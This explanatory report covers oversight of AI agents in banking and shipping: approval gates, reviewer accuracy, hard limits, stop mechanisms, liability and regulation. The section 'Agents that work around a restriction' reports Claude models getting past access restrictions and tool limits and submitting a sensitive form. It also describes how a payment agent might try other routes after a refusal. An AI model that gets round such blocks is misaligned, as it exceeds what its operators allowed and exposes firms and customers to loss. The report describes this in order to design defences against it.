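A firm can often reduce the possible loss or the delay instead of requiring a person's approval, as when a lender first restores $500 of an $8,000 credit line. But acting in stages helps only if the firm learns something between stages. If a company pays £100 of an £18,000 invoice to a supplier's new account, the payment could go through even if the account belongs to a fraudster. The company learns whether the account is the supplier's only if it calls the supplier on a known number and asks whether the £100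 arrived.

Other work doesn't always have to stop while an action awaits approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that holds only the steps that depend on that action. While a tanker's owner considers a detour, an agent could compare fuel prices and draft a message to the charterer, but not book fuel along the new route. Once the owner approves, the system should check the held steps again, because prices or the danger may have changed.

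Under a cancellation period, the system announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless somebody objects. Nobody has to respond when the action is right, so the reviewing cost falls almost to zero, but people also pay less attention. Suppose an alert to two directors leads them to stop 30% of frauds, a phone call to the supplier stops 80% and costs £10, and 1 in 200 payments is fraudulent:

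| Payment | Average saving from a cancellation period | Average saving from a phone call, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £1.50 | Loss of £6 |
| £18,000 | £27 | £62 |

The cancellation period is better for the smaller payment and the call for the larger one, provided that the delay does no harm. The alert must also reach someone who would recognize the error, so if the customer's phone number has changed recently, the bank should send it to the old number as well.

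A framework published by Singapore's central bank in July 2026 combines several of these responses. It is voluntary and is not regulatory guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Under the framework, software checks each action an agent proposes and approves it, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore reports. Flagging suits actions that the firm can still reverse when somebody reads the flag, but it comes too late for an instant payment and can only help with later ones.

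When no reviewer answers, IMDA recommends denying the action by default, which is right for most payments but can be expensive near a deadline. If missing the deadline for a right action would cost D, going ahead is better on average when

p × L < (1 − p) × D

For a £10,000 payment with a 1% chance of being wrong, the system should go ahead if missing the deadline would cost more than about £100. At a 10% chance, that threshold rises to about £1,100. The formula has the same weaknesses as the review rule, so the firm shouldn't use it for a payment that could ruin the business.

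The default can also fall between approval and refusal. A lender's system could restore $500 of credit while the full request waits, and a tanker could sail on but stop outside the danger area. Hsu and colleagues require agents that act without real-time approval to have a tested safe state. The test should include an infrastructure failure, because a default that needs the same cloud service as the agent may fail at the same moment. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, stresses that banks must keep control of their AI during such failures.

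## Whether human approvers catch the errors

Requiring human approval does little good if the approver misses most of the errors. Citibank has twice approved enormous payments by mistake. Neither case involved AI, but both show that several people can check the same payment and all miss the error.

### Two payments that people had approved

In August 2020 Citibank, which handled the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It sent them over $900 million of its own money, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022). A contractor in India, the contractor's supervisor and a Citibank manager in the United States had all approved the transfer.

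The trial court found that the bank's software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and diverted the principal to an internal account. To divert it, staff had to fill in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The contractor filled in only "principal", and both reviewers thought that was enough. The software then warned that money would leave the bank but did not show how much. Because all three people misunderstood the screen in the same way, the two reviews did not catch the error.

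Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to give back more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 a judge let them keep it under New York's "discharge for value" rule, which protects a creditor who is repaid without knowing that the payment was a mistake. The lenders had received exactly what Revlon owed them. In September 2022 an appeal court reversed the ruling 3–0, holding that the lenders had been on notice of a mistake. It pointed out that the debt was not due for another three years (Insurance Journal, *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer*, 2022).

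In April 2024 Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official missed the error, according to Fortune (2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. The bank reversed the entry a few hours later.

Citibank could correct the second mistake by itself because the $81 trillion was only an entry in its own books. The Revlon money had gone to other institutions, so Citibank needed their consent or a court order to get it back. The size of the second error probably helped too. If the bank had credited $81,000, its balances would have looked almost normal, and the customer could have spent the money within 90 minutes.

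### How often people approve what they should refuse

In the closest experiment to an approval gate for AI agents, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, November 2026). In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent asked to send the auditor an ordinarily named file that it had built from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

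Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done cut it to 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated in a sentence, and approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and fourth is too large to be.

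In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to review every action approved these seven 40% of the time. The figure falls to 32% without a harmless phone call to the airport, which accounted for almost a third of these approvals. For a second group, an AI reviewer cleared eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time.

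In a third experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table shows both kinds of error in all three studies.

| Study and what the reviewer saw | Wrong action or advice accepted | Right action or advice refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% | 8% |
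| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 24% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 40% | 6% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), advice only | 56% | 32% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separate assessments with explanations | 65% | 23% |

Explanations made people in the car study agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, but they would have scored 75% by always following the AI's advice. Linked evidence helped the volunteers judging agents' actions much more, cutting unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points while raising wrong refusals by only 6 points. This is probably because the volunteers saw facts about what the agent had done, while the car buyers saw the AI's arguments for its own opinion.

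For the $8,000 credit line with a 1% error rate, a reviewer as good as the first group would prevent an average of $36 in losses per case, and one as good as the fourth group about $61. The fourth group's extra refusals of good cases would cost about $2 per case, and each decision would take 17 seconds longer. If a bank's staff respond to better evidence as the volunteers did, it is worth the $2 and the extra time.

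Experience also helps, but only partly. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

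People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if somebody tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. A chatbot that had always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback, but only 21% when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. A payments reviewer may not get such prompt feedback, because they may hear about a fraud weeks later or never.

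### Loan officers and fraud analysts

Professional lenders often make the opposite mistake and overrule good advice. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 American loan specialists, with 12 years' experience on average, to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. The specialists decided correctly about 68% of the time on their own and 70% when they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time.

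Telling the specialists only whether the AI's estimate was above or below 50% raised their accuracy to 74%. They gave too much weight to their own impression, and a yes or no was harder to dismiss than a score of 55. But the AI had the same application information as the specialists, so they had nothing to add. Human review under these conditions is likely to make a bank's decisions worse.

A Chinese small-business lender let AI make loan decisions alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back to make the final decision after a short online interview with the applicant. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommendations would have earned. On average the officers did better, and they added more when their notes recorded things the AI could not easily learn, such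 as whether a borrower's family would help or why the borrower was being sued. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether the officers were right to refuse other applicants.

In another field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) found that loan evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gain came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons did not overrule it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, especially ones where its reasons contradicted each other. The corrections mainly helped good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused.

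In a 2022 experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts judged real transactions, each with 112 recorded features. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that none of three kinds of explanation helped the analysts more than seeing the model's score alone. An explanation probably helps only when it lets reviewers spot a contradiction they are able to judge.

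Professionals also don't reliably correct an AI's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that when human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions, they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

### What 6,000 approvals a day would take

Suppose a bank's AI agents send 6,000 payments a day for approval, and a proper check takes three minutes. That is 18,000 minutes, or 300 hours. If each reviewer works 7.5 hours a day, the bank needs 40 full-time staff, before allowing for breaks, holidays or any payment that needs a phone call. With fewer staff, the time per payment shrinks:

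| Reviewers | Time per payment | What fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | Read the request, open the invoice, compare the account number with the supplier's record |
| 10 | 45 seconds | Read the request and glance at one document |
| 2 | 9 seconds | Read the request |

The last row is plausible. The people who approved every action in Yan's study took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, a reviewer can notice a strange amount or an unfamiliar name but can't check whether a familiar supplier's account number has changed.

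In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, a hurried reviewer has a reason to approve. Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of agents damaging files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session.

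The best evidence from lending is that the Chinese officers added less profit during peak hours and on working days around national holidays. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. But time pressure can also help. In a pathology experiment cited in *What's the Difference?* (2026), an AI's agreement was less likely to make doctors keep a wrong estimate when they were short of time. More time is useful only if the reviewer has something independent to check.

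Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. If 0.1% of the 6,000 daily payments are wrong, the 40 reviewers receive six errors a day between them. Each reviewer therefore sees one about every seven working days, after roughly 1,000 correct payments. In the experiments, between a quarter and a half of the cases were wrong, and participants knew they were being studied, so their catch rates are probably higher than a bank would see in routine work.

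Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a more accurate system can produce worse results once a person is involved. Similarly, 47% of maritime professionals said they would check much less once an output had proved reliable.

The easiest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If fixed limits let the bank release 95% of the payments without review, 300 remain, and two people can spend three minutes on each.

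### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that oversight rules can protect the firm and the AI's maker more than the customer. Suppose a reviewer with nine seconds per payment approves a fraud. The record shows the reviewer's name and the time of the approval, but not who decided to hire two reviewers instead of 40 or who designed a screen that omits the supplier's old account number. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash.

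The system may also have shaped the reviewer's judgment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that an operator can remain responsible for a decision while the software redirects the operator's attention and confidence. On this view, a rule that requires only a human signature may be worse than no rule, because it lets a firm run a system that nobody would accept without the signature.

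Defenders of human review reply that this objection applies to bad review. Linked evidence more than halved unsafe approvals, the Chinese loan officers earned their employer money, and a third employee did catch the $81 trillion error. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites British child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, though it otherwise stresses how often oversight fails. It calls for a legal requirement to test whether overseers can do the job.

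A firm can best settle the matter by testing its own reviewers, because both sides describe real workplaces. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have the competence and authority to intervene, but a bank could document compliance without knowing whether its reviewers catch 20% of errors or 80%. If it has never measured that rate, it has little basis for blaming a reviewer who missed an error.

### What makes an approval real

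The reviewer needs evidence from outside the AI's own summary. If a deceived agent describes a payment as "monthly invoice, usual supplier", a reviewer who reads only that description will be deceived too. Hossain and colleagues took their evidence from separate software that recorded what the agent did. For a payment, the screen should show the total leaving the bank, the account it is going to and when that account last changed, all taken from the bank's records. At Citibank, a line comparing the outgoing $900 million with the $7.8 million due would have made the mistake obvious. The monitor in Hossain and colleagues' software missed 13 of 120 violations in tests, so a reviewer should also be able to open the underlying records.

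*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends requiring reviewers to form their own judgment before they see the AI's, and to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. The evidence for the first recommendation is mixed. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether loan specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first, and the order made no systematic difference. But those specialists mostly trusted the AI too little, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who trust it too much.

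A bank can set each reviewer's maximum workload by measuring how long a careful review takes. If managers let the time per case shrink when the queue grows, reviewers will still sign off on every payment but will check fewer of them carefully.

Targets and bonuses can weaken a human approver's authority to refuse. A September 2025 briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls it a mistake to assume that human operators have the authority to decide. At the Chinese lender, officers who had fallen behind their colleagues in loans approved added less value. Incentives can also discourage people from looking at an AI's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people playing lenders wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonus depended on repayment. The explanations could have revealed that the AI penalized women or non-white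 borrowers.

A bank can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the queue, such as an invoice with an altered account number, and counting how many they stop. Other software must block the planted payments in case the reviewers miss them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a bank that plants only large errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

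Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, it is probably between 50% and 70%. One planted error per reviewer per day would add only 40 cases to the bank's 6,000 and give it 800 results for the whole team in 20 working days. Each reviewer would also see an error about once a day instead of once every seven days. Telling reviewers straight away whether they caught the error gives them the feedback that made people in the chatbot experiment more sceptical.

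A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each catches 60% and they work independently, they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors and catch 84%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, the pair catches 64%, for twice the staff time. To decide independently, the second reviewer should not know what the first decided, and should preferably look at different records. The employee who found the $81 trillion error was looking at account balances, where it showed up in a different form.

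Adding a second AI is cheaper, but similar models tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Two human reviewers refuse more good payments than one. If each independently blocks 5% of good payments and either can stop a payment, together they block almost 10%. Independent double review therefore suits the few payments that are very large and cannot be reversed. If the reviewers disagree, the payment should go to a third person who can call the customer.

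## Limits, stops and responsibility when an action goes wrong

Even a perfect approver cannot catch a fault that occurs when software carries out the approved instruction. Such a fault occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight's software was not AI, but it lacked the same checks that an AI agent needs.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

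Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US securities regulator, traces the failure to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

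In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because the old function no longer detected when to stop. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost over $460 million.

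There was nothing wrong with the 212 orders, so a person who had reviewed each one would have approved them all.

The SEC found that a second technician could have spotted the missed server. Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Either precaution might have prevented this fault, but a check on the orders leaving the router would have worked whatever the cause. Knight did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, and its financial limits could not block orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that day, so a limit that could block orders would have stopped the router almost at once.

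Staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started Power Peg too.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required better controls. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset total credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm, as well as orders that have an abnormal price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months earlier, but certified only that Knight had "processes"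 to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Six hard limits

A cap on the size of each action stops a single large mistake, such as Citibank's payment of $900 million when $7.8 million was due. It would not have helped Knight Capital, because its trades averaged about 100 shares each.

A cap on the running total stops small errors from adding up, but it has to count actions that are still under way. Suppose an agent with a daily cap of £100,000 has paid out £80,000 and sent another £15,000 that has not yet settled. If the software counts only settled payments, it could allow a further £20,000, bringing the total to £115,000. Knight's limits had this flaw because they ignored outstanding orders. To avoid it, the software should deduct each payment from the allowance when the agent submits it, and add the amount back if the payment fails. A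 firm also needs a combined cap for all its agents, because 50 agents with £100,000 each could spend £5 million on the same mistake.

A list of permitted payees blocks payments of any size to anyone not on it. The list must contain account numbers as well as names, or it would not stop a fraudster who sends new bank details in a real supplier's name. The agent must not be able to edit the list. For a tanker, a list of permitted ports can prevent an order to sail somewhere the contract or the insurance excludes. But a ship can reach a permitted port such as Rotterdam either through the Red Sea or around Africa, so the company also needs a list of closed sea areas and software that checks each route against it before the order reaches the master.

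Credentials that expire prevent an agent, or a thief who has stolen its key, from acting after the job is over. Knight's Power Peg code still worked nine years after the firm stopped using it. For the wallet described earlier, with a cap of $100 a day, limiting the thief's access to eight hours instead of a whole weekend cuts the largest possible loss from $400 to $200. A credential can also expire halfway through a job, so the software should check how much time the credential has left before starting.

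Protection against duplicates matters most when a connection fails. If an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the reply was lost. Sending the payment again may pay the supplier twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference. A bank that receives the same reference twice makes the payment once and repeats its first answer. Ordinary software should derive the reference from the invoice, because if the AI makes up a new one for each attempt, the bank cannot recognize the duplicate.

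A stop has to work during an action whether or not the agent cooperates, so it should cut the connection that carries instructions out of the firm. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points out that finance's existing emergency brakes take minutes or longer, while agents act in milliseconds. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading, so it would have lost roughly $50 million while a manager took five minutes to decide. A manual stop button is useful, but breaching a limit should also trigger the stop automatically.

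Stopping too much is also dangerous. If a bank halts all its payments at noon, other banks may run short of cash. The bank should be able to stop just one agent or one kind of payment, and whoever is on duty should be allowed to do so without asking a superior.

### Agents that work around a restriction

Knight's router could not look for another route to the exchange, but an AI agent may do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In another, it got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites, though Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world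 impact.

A list of cases cannot show how often agents try to get around a block, or whether they would do so with a bank's money. But it is reason enough not to assume an agent will give up when software refuses a payment. If it has been told to pay a supplier today, it might try a company card, a second account or several smaller payments. The cap therefore has to cover every route by which money can leave, and the agent should have only the credentials it needs for the job.

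*Beyond the Black Box*, by IBM Promontory, a consultancy that advises banks on regulation, recommends testing whether an agent respects a refusal and watching for repeated retries and attempts at unauthorized access. A bank could go further and suspend any agent that tries a second route after a refusal until a person has reviewed what it was doing. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a limit that doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

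### Putting right a half-finished action

When Knight finally stopped its router, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, which caused its loss. Stopping an agent likewise prevents further errors, but somebody still has to sort out what it has already done.

Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 invoices, averaging £2,000 each, when a limit stops it after 600:

| State of the payment | Number | What to do |
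|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the bank | 590 | Check payees and amounts, and ask quickly for any wrong payment back |
| Sent, but no answer received | 10 | Look them up in the bank's records, and resend only under the same reference |
| Not sent | 400 | Hold until the cause is known, but pay urgent ones by hand |

If staff restarted the job from the beginning without protection against duplicates, they would pay 590 suppliers twice, at a cost of £1.18 million. They should check each payment's status in the bank's records, because the agent's log may contain the error that triggered the stop.

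A transfer inside a bank can also stop halfway, after the software has taken money from one customer but before it has credited the other. Banks generally record the money in a holding account, where staff can see whose it is and either finish the transfer or return it. Reversing a transaction isn't always safer than finishing it. If the agent has sold pounds to buy dollars for a payment due that afternoon, buying the pounds back would cost money and make the payment late, so a person should first check whether the payment was right. These cases are rarer when the agent leaves its commitment steps until last, as in staged action.

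A stop partway through is harder to handle with a ship because the ship keeps moving. Suppose software is rerouting the LR2 tanker around Africa. Somebody stops the software after it has sent the new course to the master, given up the canal booking and ordered fuel in South Africa, but before it has told the charterer or the insurers. The ship is now following the new route while the charterer and insurers are still relying on the old one.

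The company's first task is to have a named person send the master an instruction, perhaps to slow down and stay outside any danger area. A stop that also cut off messages to the ship would therefore make things worse. Then somebody has to list the bookings and who has been told what, choose one route, get the charterer's consent and the insurers' confirmation for it, and cancel the bookings it doesn't need. The route should be settled first, and any argument over who pays for canceled fuel left until later, because each extra day on the wrong course can delay the ship by two days.

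### Who answers for the loss

The firm that uses an AI agent is usually the first to be held responsible when an action goes wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Better Markets quotes Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, who explains that AI lacks the capacity to be an "agent" in the legal sense. The law treats it as a tool, and the company that gave it authority remains responsible. The Air Canada case concerned wrong information and a small sum, so it is a limited guide to how a court would treat a $50 million payment.

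A named manager rarely pays for customers' losses but can face a penalty for careless supervision. The SEC brought its case against Knight, not its chief executive, but Britain's rules also hold senior managers personally responsible. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. A manager who approves an AI agent by relying on the vendor's assurances could face a similar penalty.

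The software supplier's liability depends mostly on its contract, and many contracts cap it at about a year's fees. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for an agent that loses $5 million, such a cap leaves the bank with at least $4.8 million of the loss. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software makers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a customer's money going to the wrong account.

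The customer bears any loss that nobody else has to repay. This can happen because the law assigns the loss to the customer, as it often does when a person has authorized their own agent to pay, or because the customer can't prove what went wrong or doesn't try. Families suing the American insurer UnitedHealth allege that it used an AI model with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients, and relied on few of them appealing. A court has let the case proceed but has not decided whether the allegations are true.

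Escrow and specialized insurance for agents' transactions could fill part of the gap, but ordinary policies may not. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found significant gaps in standard cover. The report also found that the number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though the 2021 number must have been small because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

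### Whether the American guidance reaches AI agents

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer from relying on a faulty model. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving", as well as software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it. If a bank uses a scorecard to estimate the risk of restoring a customer's credit and an AI agent to act on that estimate, the guidance covers only the scorecard.

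Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG (2026) notes that they can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also promised to ask for comments on banks' use of AI agents.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with its framework for examiners, which does cover agents. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what examiners may consider, including whether a bank has named accountable executives and tested how it would suspend an agent and recover. But this framework sets no enforceable requirements either. Neither document obliges a bank to put automatic blocks on its payment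 agents similar to those American brokers have had to put on their orders since 2011.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Some officials want firmer rules. State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), published in September. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

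Britain has no equivalent exclusion. The PRA's principles on model risk, *SS1/23*, took effect in May 2024 and define a model broadly enough to include AI. The PRA expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its models, but the principles apply only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. In Singapore, the central bank's July 2026 framework is voluntary, but the guidelines the central bank proposed in November 2025 expressly include AI agents and would apply to all financial institutions.

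### Discretion or strict liability

Banks and their advisers argue that firms should choose their own controls. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that regulators left agents out because the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework, but adds that banks must still manage the risk. IBM Promontory argues that people can't review every action at machine speed, so they should set the limits within which agents work. Those limits differ between banks, since a payment cap that suits a small local bank would be far too low for a global one. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

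Knight's history weakens the case for trusting firms to judge their own controls. In 2011, its staff concluded that its controls satisfied the market access rule after listing them and confirming that each worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router failed. Later that year, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but didn't look for others. Knight's history doesn't show that rules are enough either, because the rule was already in force.

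Better Markets wants a firm to be responsible for everything its AI agent does. It expects courts to move towards strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, the usual alternative, the victim has to show that the firm was careless, which is difficult when neither side can fully explain what the AI did.

The choice between strict liability and negligence affects what a firm spends on safety. Suppose a control costs a bank £40,000 a year and would cut customers' losses from £100,000 to £30,000. If the bank must cover all the losses, the control saves it £70,000, so it buys the control. If only one victim in five can prove negligence, the control saves the bank only £14,000, so it does better to let customers take the losses. Strict liability also leaves the bank free to choose its own controls, so it is compatible with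 much of what the industry is asking for.

Strict liability works less well when the loss exceeds what the firm can pay, which is one reason to require caps in advance. It also does little when thousands of agents withdraw deposits at once, because no single firm caused the run. Better Markets accepts that this problem is unsolved.

A badly drafted rule could also make banks too cautious. If a bank had to pay for every fraudulent payment its agent released but not for the harm from payments it wrongly held, it would hold more payments, and most held payments are legitimate. The rule would have to cover both, although a house sale lost because of a held payment is much harder to value than a missing £18,000.
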